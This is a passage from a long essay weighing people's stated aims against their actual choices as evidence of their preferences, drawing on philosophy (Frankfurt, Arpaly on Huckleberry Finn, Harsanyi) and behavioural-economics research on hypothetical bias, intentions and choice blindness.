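People sometimes avow aims that almost nothing in their past choices reflects. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have, or have only dimly. A student signs up for a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music, which currently bores her. Her listening history is all pop, and she may doze off during the symphonies.

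Anyone who inferred her preferences from that history would advise her to drop the class. But she is taking it because she doesn't yet value the music as its lovers do. Callard thinks such a person acts on "proleptic reasons". These have one side that makes sense to her now, such as a good grade or the company of a friend who loves Brahms, and another that she will fully understand only if she succeeds.

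Critics have doubted that this needs a special kind of reason. On their view, the student already partly grasps the value and is deepening her understanding of it. On either view, her past choices are a poor guide to an aim she has barely begun to act on, and they are least reliable while she is trying to change. Her avowal is a better guide to the direction of the change, though she can't describe very well what she is coming to value.

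This idea is easy to abuse, since anyone with an embarrassing record can claim to be becoming a different person. But aspiration is a kind of learning, and learning leaves evidence. If the student never listens to anything the teacher recommends and has no interest in why other people like it, Watson's test applies to her too, and after a term or two her claim looks doubtful.

### Huckleberry Finn

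Most readers find what Frankfurt's addict and Callard's student avow more attractive than what they do, but the reverse is true of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near a place where Jim expects to be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that he is helping to rob a woman who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to say that he is black, and tells them he is white. Afterwards he blames himself for weakness.

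The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), treats Huck's principles as sincerely his own and the episode as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy. All the arguments Huck can think of favour turning Jim in. He has only a feeling against doing so, which Bennett doesn't count as a moral judgement. Huck acts on the feeling, never works out what was wrong with the principle, and decides that he had better not bother with morality.

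Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who seems to have felt some sympathy for his victims and to have overcome it for the sake of his principles. He concludes that people should continue to feel sympathy and use it to check their principles. He doesn't think they should always act on it, since a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor would be wrong to let sympathy stop the examination. On this reading, Huck's avowal correctly states what he is committed to, though we can be glad that he failed to live up to it.

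Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck protects Jim because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is an excellent moral reason and not a mere feeling. During their weeks together, she argues, Huck has talked with Jim about hopes and fears very like his own and has come to see him as a fellow human being, although he never puts this to himself in words. Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for acting on this reason even though he believes he is doing wrong. In her view, a person's considered judgement can be a worse guide to his reasons than what he does against that judgement.

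The story supports Arpaly's view of what moves Huck. He protects Jim again later in the book by tearing up a letter that would have betrayed him, though he believes he will go to hell for it. One lapse might be weakness, but repeated loyalty despite that belief seems to come from something he cares about deeply.

Huck's case is awkward for the other accounts. He seems to want his conscience to win, so on Frankfurt's view his loyalty to Jim is the alien force, like the addict's craving. Watson might reply that Huck's conscience is only his upbringing, but Watson's example was a person who no longer sees any justification for what she was brought up to feel, and Huck still thinks his conscience is justified. Even when calm, he would probably defend the property rights of slaveholders. Moran's account fits part of the case, since Huck can't avow that Jim's freedom matters and is in that sense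 estranged from his own best motive. But what Huck sincerely avows still favors turning Jim in.

### Commitments and motives

Huck's case suggests separating what a person is committed to from what actually moves him, since an avowal might be right about only one of them. A person is committed to what he has decided in favour of and will accept criticism for failing to do. Huck has authority over his commitments, and he is right that he has accepted the rules he grew up with. He has no special authority over what moves him, and Arpaly's explanation of what he did is better than his own, which is that he lacked courage.

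The student's statements divide in the same way. If she says she means to finish her degree, she is taking on a commitment. If she says she watches videos because she is tired, she is offering an explanation. The tutor may have a better one, and her sleep record could prove her wrong. If Simler and Hanson are right about students' hidden motives, she may be wrong about why she wants the degree and still be firmly committed to finishing it.

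People can also deceive themselves about their commitments, which is why Watson requires a moment free of self-deception. A man may insist that he intends to leave his job, take offence if anyone doubts it, and find a reason to turn down every offer. His friends can reasonably stop believing him, because they have noticed that he doesn't treat the intention as binding. He makes no plans around it and doesn't regard another wasted year as a failure. The student who feels that she has let herself down after each lost evening does treat her commitment as binding.

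Insincere avowals are a simpler case in theory. If a student says she wants the degree, but says so only to please her tutor, she hasn't taken a stand, so her words have no authority. But the authority of avowals doesn't help a listener recognise which ones are sincere. He has to rely on ordinary evidence, such as what she had to gain by saying it.

### Observers and the "true self"

Anyone who overrules a person's avowal by appealing to that person's deeper aims needs a way to tell which aims are deeper. Psychologists have found uncomfortable results when studying how people make this judgment.

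Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people how far someone's behaviour reflected their "true self", who they are deep down. In the first study, participants considered people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and were more likely to see the true self in the good behaviour than in the bad. The second study repeated this result and found that observers' own moral values influenced what they thought another person's true self was.

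The finding has held up, with a smaller effect. Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies using a plan registered in advance, and FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as successful. The effect was measured by partial eta squared, the share of variation in the answers associated with the direction of the change, after setting aside variation due to other measured factors. When participants had to choose between fixed answers, it was 0.39 in the original first study (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23), about half the original size but still large for a psychology experiment.

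One case from this research shows how the bias affects judgments of a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely to place his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief. So people don't follow a general rule that feelings lie deeper than principles, or the reverse.

The same bias affects judgements about what people value. Earlier studies had found that people's beliefs about what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he has shown weakness of will all depend on whether they approve of his behaviour. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) used the materials from those studies in five experiments to test whether beliefs about a true self could explain this pattern. They again found that people generally tend to think the true self is good.

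These results also weaken at least one popular argument for avowals. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self, which seems to confirm Frankfurt's theory. But they also approve of giving up heroin, which may be why they feel this way. Knobe uses a reversed version of the case to argue that her second-order desires aren't what matters. Suppose Sandra felt drawn to a sober life and wished she could get rid of that feeling and enjoy her heroin in peace. Frankfurt's theory implies that the real Sandra wants the heroin, but few people would be comfortable saying so. Huck's admirers should be a little suspicious of their own judgment for the same reason. Arpaly argues that his loyalty to Jim runs deep, but many readers will have believed this before they heard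 the argument.

The experiments measure how people attribute a true self, mostly to strangers in short descriptions. They show that feeling sure you have seen what someone really wants is weak evidence that you have, because approving of the wish can be enough to produce the feeling. A tutor who admires scholarship will tend to think a student's hopes for the degree reveal what she really wants, while a friend who thinks university is a waste of money may think the same of the evenings when she puts her books away. The experiments don't show that such attributions are false, since an observer can approve of an aim that really is the deeper one.

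Overruling someone also changes how one treats her. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes an "objective attitude", in which people regard someone as something to manage, treat and control instead of as a person to argue with or resent. Strawson thinks this attitude is appropriate towards somebody who is deluded, and notes that a psychoanalyst adopts a version of it to make it less necessary. The student isn't deluded, so if her tutor doubts that she wants the degree, he can show her the log and ask what she makes of it. If he still thinks he knows her aims better than she does, he needs evidence that would convince somebody who didn't share his opinion of degrees. The most useful evidence of that kind would be that she changed her mind after looking at the log.

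## The view that both are imperfect evidence of an underlying preference

Suppose the student does look at her log and changes her mind. She had told her tutor that she had time for both the videos and the degree, and she had spent her evenings as if that were true. Her words and her actions rested on the same mistake. An observer who wants to know what she prefers might therefore discount both and ask what she would want if she knew how the hours added up.

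People who think that words and choices are both imperfect evidence extend this reasoning to every kind of error. They treat her statements and her viewing as a doctor treats readings from two unreliable thermometers. Either reading may be wrong, but the doctor can learn from both because the patient has a temperature regardless of what the thermometers show.

### What a person would want with the facts

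The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those a person shows in her behaviour, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to choosing rationally. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi counts both what people say and what they choose as signs of their actual preferences, and calls the corrected version their informed preferences.

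His simplest example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment, but B would do almost nothing for him and he needs medicine A. Ron's words and his choice both indicate that he prefers B, but he would prefer A if he knew the medical facts. The case is easy because Ron clearly wants to get well.

Drug addiction is harder because the user may know all the facts. His health and his family give him reasons to stop, while the euphoria and the misery of withdrawal give him reasons to go on. Harsanyi thinks only the user's own considered judgement can settle which he prefers. If he decides after careful reflection to quit, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, then quitting is his real preference even though he usually gives in to the urge. If he reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on, that is his real preference. Caplan's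 test is whether the user could stop if someone held a gun to his head, whereas Harsanyi would ask him what he thinks and then look for behaviour that supports his answer.

Harsanyi also rules out preferences that he calls spurious. Some show up in behaviour, as when a neurotic person washes his hands dozens of times a day under a compulsion he would love to be rid of. Others show up in speech, as when people pretend to have fashionable tastes and may end up convincing themselves. A student who has talked herself into wanting a degree because everyone she admires has one might be an example.

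Harsanyi identifies informed preferences with a person's true interests, but people can knowingly put something else ahead of their own good, as the student would if she wanted the degree only to keep her promise to her father. Johansson-Stenman (2002), in *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed*, points out that even perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning wouldn't prevent this. Nobody can observe an informed preference, which is a more pressing difficulty for someone who wants to know what she values. Harsanyi himself calls it a theoretical construct, so an observer needs a way to estimate it from what people say and do.

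### Six ways to estimate it

Beshears and colleagues offer six methods for inferring underlying preferences. They first list signs that a choice may be misleading: the person chose passively, the decision was complex, she had little experience of it, somebody was marketing an option to her, or the benefits and drawbacks came at different times. Nearly all of these apply to the student's evenings. Autoplay picks the next video, a company profits if she keeps watching, and tonight's viewing harms her performance in an exam months away.

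*Structural estimation* is the most ambitious method. A researcher writes a model of behaviour with a separate number for each influence, finds the numbers that best fit the person's choices, and then states which influences deserve to count. The student's data might include what she picks for tonight and for an evening next week. From these the researcher could estimate how much she cares about the degree, separately from her present bias (the extra weight she gives to whatever is immediate), and then calculate what she would do without that bias. This method forces the researcher to state his assumptions openly, but if the model is wrong, the estimate of her preference will be wrong too.

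Requiring an *active decision* removes the default. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them unless they objected. The two groups' views about saving are unlikely to have differed that much. When employers instead make everyone say yes or no by a deadline, enrolment tends to be between those levels, closer to the level under automatic enrolment. Similarly, an app that stopped after every video and asked the student whether she wanted another would show how much of her viewing depends on autoplay.

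*Asymptotic choice* means giving more weight to what people do once they have had time to learn. New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience, and each fee makes a person a third less likely to pay the same fee the following month. The early fees evidently don't reflect what new holders want. For the student, this method would measure what she watches in her third year on the app and disregard her first month. But Beshears and colleagues recommend it for stable environments, and her feed changes as it adapts to what keeps her watching. Practice can also entrench a habit, so the method used alone would treat the behaviour of people who have smoked for thirty years as the best evidence of what smokers want.

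*Aggregated revealed preferences* are averages over many people. If similar students misjudge their evenings at random, some watching more than they want and others less, their average may be close to what they all prefer. But this only works if the errors cancel out. Workers who put their savings into their employer's shares tend to err in the same direction, because on average they believe the shares are safer than a diversified fund. Similarly, if the app keeps every student up too late, their average viewing time will be too high. If some students love the videos while others regret them, the average describes neither group.

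*Reported preferences* are what people say when asked. In a survey that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year but started again. A model that explained only their smoking would leave out their attempts to quit. Beshears and colleagues don't take self-reports at face value, but they observe that people also choose things to impress others, so that motive isn't a reason to ignore self-reports alone. They also suggest asking people how confident they are in their choices. In one experiment, people who chose cheap index funds tended to be more confident than those who chose expensive ones. The tutor could ask the student how sure she is that last night was well spent. Her answer may tell him more than asking again whether she wants the degree.

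In this paper, *informed preferences* are the choices of people with relevant training, along with the advice of outside experts. Unlike Harsanyi's informed preferences, which are hypothetical, these choices are ones that people actually make. For example, an observer could record how the student spends her evenings after she has seen her log and learned how much study her course usually takes. Beshears and colleagues warn that some education is little more than marketing, and a university's talk on the value of finishing a degree might be an example.

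They regard the methods as complementary but offer no formula for combining them. If the student watched much less without autoplay, watched less still after seeing the log, and said confidently that she wanted to watch less, an observer could reasonably conclude that two hours is more than she prefers. But she might watch less without autoplay, say she wants to give up videos altogether, and watch three hours a night by her final year. The observer would then have to decide which method to trust, and couldn't do so using the methods alone.

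### Keeping only the choices that agree

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach, which avoids guessing at what lies behind a person's choices. They describe a choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day, the order of the options or the default. Option *x* ranks above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions. If she picks *x* under some conditions and *y* under others, the observer leaves them unranked.

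A ranking built this way can't be circular. Suppose it put *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. If a person were offered all three, *x* would rule out *y*, *y* would rule out *z*, and *z* would rule out *x*. She would have nothing left to choose, yet people in her position do choose something.

At noon the student would choose to spend the evening on coursework, but at ten that night she chooses videos, so the method doesn't rank those two evenings. Perhaps, though, she would never choose to watch until dawn and sleep through an exam if she could watch for two hours and then take the exam. If so, the observer can say that she ranks the second option higher, without deciding whether her choices at noon or at ten better reflect who she is.

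The evenings it leaves unranked are the ones the tutor was asking about. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices when there is good evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the observer could discard everything she chooses at ten o'clock, her noon ranking would stand. But at ten she understands that she is watching videos and not studying, so to discard those choices the observer needs another reason to think they are mistakes.

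### Asking people to correct their own choices

One possible reason a choice is imperfect evidence of a preference is that the person herself would call it a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people call their own choices mistakes when those choices break basic rules of consistency. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and ran in three stages.

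In the first stage, participants decided whether to let rules choose for them. Six were rules that economists standardly accept, such as transitivity, which says that a person who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. If a participant accepted this rule, it would pick A for her, and if she declined it, she would choose between A and C herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck also mixed in the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A, to catch people who agree to whatever an experimenter offers. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites only about 10% of the time.

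Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers selected these choices because people in earlier studies had broken the rules on them. Accepting a rule seemed to do little to help participants follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and their revised decisions could determine what they were paid. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and kept both in 37%. The few remaining cases were mixtures.

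So people were more than three times as likely to give up the choice as to give up the rule. This is good evidence that at least some inconsistent choices are mistakes by the chooser's own standards, and not only by an economist's. But people left the conflict unresolved too often to ignore. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They treat that result as only suggestive, but one would not expect it if careful reasoning alone drove the revisions. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that only a handful of experiments have tested whether people regard such violations as mistakes, and that the two main approaches both involve some "education" or "preaching".

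An example from the experiment also shows that making choices consistent may not reveal an underlying preference. One lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, another a 40% chance of $6, and another a 20% chance of $7. A participant picks the $10 lottery from all three but picks the $6 lottery when the $7 one is absent. This breaks a rule that removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. She could satisfy the rule by picking the $10 lottery both times or the $6 lottery both times, but these revisions rank the two lotteries in opposite ways. Her revision may show that she wants to be consistent, but not necessarily that she had either ranking all along.

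### A rational agent inside the person

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that economists who look for true preferences behind faulty choices picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychology that distorts its wishes. If economists can't show that there is such an agent, they have no grounds for saying that the distortions hide a preference.

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches recounts Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's main example. Joe has enough money for cake or fruit, and he tends to take whichever the cafeteria displays prominently. Hausman had suggested that if Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, he truly prefers the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures, and may think he should sometimes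 be resolute and sometimes spontaneous. With the cake in front of him, he judges that today is a day for cake, but that evening he judges that it wasn't. He had the same information both times and needn't have reasoned badly either time. Saying that he truly prefers fruit therefore means choosing to treat his evening judgment, rather than the one he made in the cafeteria, as his true preference.

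Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, adds that the standard theory of rational choice requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another but doesn't determine which of the many consistent rankings is hers. He imagines a person who has chosen differently when an interviewer described the same options in different ways. Asked to reconsider, she says that she has no firm preference, leans one way under one description and the other way under the other, and doesn't see why she needs to change either answer. The interviewer may disapprove, but he has no evidence that she has an underlying ranking she is unaware of.

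The best-known evidence that people may lack such rankings is preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. One of their original pairs of bets was this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

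Participants chose between the bets in each pair, and separately named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Many chose the safer bet but asked more for the long shot. In the first experiment, 73% of the 173 participants asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $3.75 and asks $5 for the long shot. If her prices show what the bets are worth to her, she values the long shot more, yet she chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that choices and prices can conflict in this way, but they reproduced it,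 including with real money at stake.

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they construct it depends on the question. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes the issue as still under debate. *Preferences as fairness judgments* gives a reason to take the idea seriously: a complete and consistent ranking, unaffected by context, would place an enormous burden on the mind.

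If this is right, the thermometers are a bad comparison. The student might form a preference when her tutor asks a question and again when she spends an evening alone with her phone, just as people form preferences when they choose and when they set prices. She could sincerely rank the degree first in the tutor's office and the videos first at home, and there might be no further fact about which she prefers.

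Researchers can fit a model that removes the disagreement. Sugden examines one such method for health surveys, which Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker published in 2001. A researcher asks a person what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would make a gamble as good as living with a given illness. He then offers the same gamble and asks which state of health, if it were certain, would be equally good. A consistent person would name the original illness, but people usually name something better. Bleichrodt and his colleagues estimated how strongly people react to losses and how they distort probabilities. When they removed both effects from the model, most of the discrepancy disappeared. Sugden accepts this as evidence that people's reactions to losses cause the discrepancy. But he thinks the preference that remains after the correction is the person's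 "true" preference only because the researchers have defined it that way.

### What survives the objection

Preference reversal does not show that people have no stable preferences. The two bets have almost the same average value, so a small influence can change which one a person favors. But everybody in the experiment would rather win $16 than $4. Bernheim and Rangel's partial ranking would keep that sort of preference and leave the two bets unranked. Similarly, the student may firmly prefer graduating to failing but have no settled ranking of coursework and videos on a particular evening.

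Sugden describes another way to keep the correction methods, without claiming that they uncover an underlying preference. A health service has to decide which treatments to fund, and it owes the public consistent reasons for its decisions. Its planners can smooth out people's inconsistent answers to build a usable measure, provided they admit that the smoothing reflects their own judgements. Sugden calls this regularisation. It makes sense for a health service, but the tutor has no need to impose a consistent ranking on the student, and if he did, he couldn't cite the result as evidence of what she wanted.

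DesRoches tries to show that Joe can have a true preference without a perfectly rational agent inside him. Suppose Joe is committed to his health. He feels positively about this commitment, sees it as giving him reasons to act, and still approves of it when he reflects. It persists across settings, and he has adopted an eating plan in light of it. DesRoches says that when Joe acts on the plan, he expresses a "values-based preference" for fruit. At the counter he may well feel that cake would be better today, but he can choose resolutely, which means sticking to the plan without reconsidering it. DesRoches compares this with drinking a litre of water beforehand to dull the craving. Both lead Joe to choose fruit, but choosing resolutely avoids the discomfort of the water.

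This gives an observer a reason to side with the man at the mirror without assuming that he reasons better. Joe made a plan, and eating the cake breaks it. The reply works less well for the Joe whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe, because he also values spontaneity and may have no plan that rules out cake today. DesRoches accepts that values-based preferences don't cover every choice. The student's case depends on what she has planned. Wanting to finish her degree is compatible with many evenings of videos, but a plan to watch none on weeknights until she submits her essay is not. An observer would mostly have to ask her whether she has made such a plan and still stands by it, so the search for an underlying preference relies on something close to the authority of avowals.

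Fanciullo rejects the idea of a perfectly rational self. He argues that even if economists could work out what such a self would prefer, its interests might differ so much from the actual person's that satisfying its preferences would leave that person unmoved. His distinction between behavioural and genuine preferences doesn't require a hidden agent. Joe takes the cake at the counter, so his behavioural preference is for cake. His genuine preference is a separate question, which depends on whether he also feels more attracted to the cake.

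Fanciullo's account of desire also suggests that people can construct a preference from desires they already had. Someone may want a glass of cold water and also want to catch her flight, but have no preference between them because she has never had to compare them. She forms one when she learns that fetching the water would make her miss the plane, though she had both desires before then. Similarly, an observer who asked the student what she wanted, watched what she did and noticed what she regretted could learn a good deal about her desires, even if she had never ranked them.

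The desires aren't entirely fixed either. Fanciullo notes that a preference for wine has stronger effects on a person who can see, smell or imagine the wine. The same is presumably true of cake at the front of a counter or a phone on a desk. An observer can therefore learn that the student both wants to watch the videos and cares about the degree, but the strength of each desire may still depend on where she is sitting.

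## How well statements match later choices

If the student's desires grow stronger or weaker with her surroundings, what she tells her tutor in his office is partly a guess about what she will want on an evening somewhere else. Researchers have checked guesses like this in hundreds of studies by asking people what they would pay, do or like, and then observing what happens in the real situation.

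### What people say they would pay

Most of the evidence on hypothetical bias concerns money. To measure the bias, researchers compare what people say they would pay with what they will pay when the purchase is real. One way to find the real figure is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. Suppose a participant says a mug is worth $8 to her. The experimenter draws a price at random. If it is $5, she has to buy the mug for $5, and if it is $10, she can't buy it. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because a claim of $12 could leave her paying $10 for a mug she values at $8. If she understates its value, she may miss the chance to buy it for $5.

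*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they offered when the purchase was real. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%. The gap was wider for expensive products, perhaps because people's budgets don't limit their hypothetical offers.

Studies that include public goods, such as a cleaner lake, tend to find larger gaps. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, covered 131 studies of public and private goods, and Hu put the average stated value at about double the actual one. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also reports a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies. But a few extreme results can dominate an average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*,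 found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35 among 83 comparisons, with a long tail of much higher ratios.

*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* found that hypothetical values averaged 3.2 times actual ones, or 1.79 times when it pooled the studies formally. The surveys of hypothetical and actual payments often differed in other aspects of their design, and those differences, rather than the payments being hypothetical, may explain some of the gap.

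In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary versions of a service, and a statistical model uses their answers to predict who will take up the real one. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to have a vaccination. The models correctly predicted the choices of 89% of the people who accepted but only 52% of those who declined. At those rates, if 30 people in 100 took a screening test, the model would have predicted that about 60 would. Accuracy varied a great deal between studies, so 60 is only a rough guide.

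Some recent experiments have found no significant difference between average answers with real and with imaginary stakes. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, warns researchers not to conclude from this that stakes don't matter. Suppose people offer $2 for a yogurt whether or not they have to pay. They might still say that a sustainability label is worth an extra $1 but pay only 20 cents more for it, and a test of the unlabelled yogurt alone wouldn't reveal the gap. In Fitzgerald's reanalysis of three experiments, imaginary stakes sometimes biased the average answer in one direction and the estimated effect of a change in the other. By the same reasoning, the student could describe her ordinary evenings accurately but be badly wrong about how much she would study if she deleted the app.

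### What people intend to do

"I want to finish my degree" is closer to an intention than to a price. People who intend to exercise do exercise more than others, but past habits could explain both the intention and the exercise. To address this problem, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experiments for *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). In each experiment, researchers had made one group's intentions stronger than a control group's and then measured what both groups did.

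Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The typical person in a treated group ranked above about 75% of the control group in strength of intention, but above only about 64% in behaviour. Intentions had less effect when people lacked control over the behaviour and when the circumstances encouraged habits. The student's evenings, with the same phone on the same desk, seem a good example of such circumstances.

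Later work on exercise found a weaker effect. Ryan Rhodes and Lori Dickau (2012) pooled 11 experiments in which intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and physical activity by only 0.15. In 2023, Katharina Feil, Julian Fritsch and Rhodes combined 25 samples totaling almost 30,000 people and found that nearly half of those who intended to be active did not do what they had intended.

In those samples, about 39% of people intended to be active and were, 33% intended to be but weren't, 26% neither intended to be nor were, and 4% were active without intending to be. Roughly 90% of the people who were active had intended to be, but so had more than half of those who weren't. Zhang and colleagues' health forecasts go wrong in much the same way. Both groups of studies suggest that people seldom do things they had no wish to do, but often say yes to things they never do. The student's tutor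 could therefore probably rely more on her saying she didn't want the degree than on her saying she did.

### The partners people describe and the people they like

What people say they want in a partner can be a poor guide to whom they like, even though they have usually thought about it. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel studied 163 students at speed-dating events. Beforehand, men put more weight than women on looks, and women put more weight than men on earning prospects. But once they had met, both qualities predicted men's and women's interest about equally, and the students' stated ideals did little to predict whom they liked.

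A four-minute date with a fellow student is a questionable test of what someone wants from a marriage. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, with 10,358 participants in 43 countries. Each participant rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner and rated a particular person on the same traits.

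People evaluated someone more favourably when that person's profile fitted their ideals, with evaluations 0.19 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of better fit. Part of this effect came from ideals that nearly everyone shares, such as kindness, and adjusting for those reduced it to 0.11. The average effect for individual traits was smaller still, at about 0.04. On these figures, a woman who says that intelligence matters unusually much to her is barely more drawn to intelligent people than anyone else is.

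Participants as a group also misjudged how much some traits affected their evaluations. Men and women understated the effect of attractiveness, women more than men. Women overstated the importance of earning potential, and men understated it.

Eastwick and colleagues inferred the weights they call "revealed preferences" from these evaluations, which record what participants said about a particular person, not what they chose. So the study mostly compares general statements with specific ones. Someone may be wrong about which traits she prefers in a partner and still be right that she likes a particular person.

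### Forecasts that don't take people at their word

Inaccurate statements can still help predict choices if they are inaccurate in a consistent way. Suppose 60% of people say they would buy one snack and 30% do, while 40% say they would buy another and 20% do. If 50% say they would buy a new snack, a shopkeeper can reasonably expect about 25% to buy it, even though half of the people who said they would buy the earlier snacks didn't.

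Douglas Bernheim and his colleagues developed this idea in *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (2013). A non-choice evaluation is any judgement about an option that doesn't commit the person to it, such as how much she would like it or whether she would buy it. The researcher collects these evaluations for many options, estimates how they relate to the share of people who actually choose each option, and uses that relationship to predict choices in a situation where nobody has chosen yet. In a laboratory experiment, the method accurately estimated how demand for a set of products would respond to price, under conditions where the usual methods either failed badly or could not be used. Bernheim and other colleagues extended the method in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (2021) and added an application outside the laboratory.

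This is good evidence that answers to hypothetical questions help predict later choices. It is weaker evidence about a particular person, because the forecasts are of how often a group chooses something. The forecasts are also judged against real choices, so a good one would include snacks that people regret buying, as the smart pantry's did.

### Explaining one's own choices

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories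 about why a person would choose something, and that an onlooker could have supplied the same theories.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt that the shoppers were wrong. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, compares each pair with the best so far, and keeps the newer one if she can't tell them apart. She will end up with the pair on the right, but she didn't like it for its position, so she is right to deny that she did. To show that she was mistaken, a researcher would have to ask about the steps she took. Other critics, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argued in the years after the original paper that people report their thoughts much better while solving a problem than when explaining the result afterward.

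People sometimes give reasons for a choice they did not make, an effect called choice blindness. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many fluently explained the choice they had not made, and some named a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

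Preferring one stranger's face to another's is a weak commitment, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg then tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people rated statements in a survey whose pages then secretly reversed two of the statements. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued unambiguously for the opposite of an opinion they had just given.

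Replications complicate this result. Researchers in Argentina (Rieznik and colleagues, 2017) also found that people accepted altered versions of their political answers, but participants were less confident in those answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions also didn't shift, unlike those of participants in a Swedish experiment. In France, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces and had a trained interviewer help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

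So people can have fairly good access to a choice and still fail to use it when a trusted experimenter hands them the wrong photograph. But in everyday life nobody has a trained interviewer, and the student's tutor is likely to hear the fluent kind of explanation. The survey participants who defended a reversed opinion may also have been making up their minds on the spot, as Moran says people do when they avow something. Their answers could then be sincere and still be bad evidence of what they had thought ten minutes earlier.

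### When statements do well

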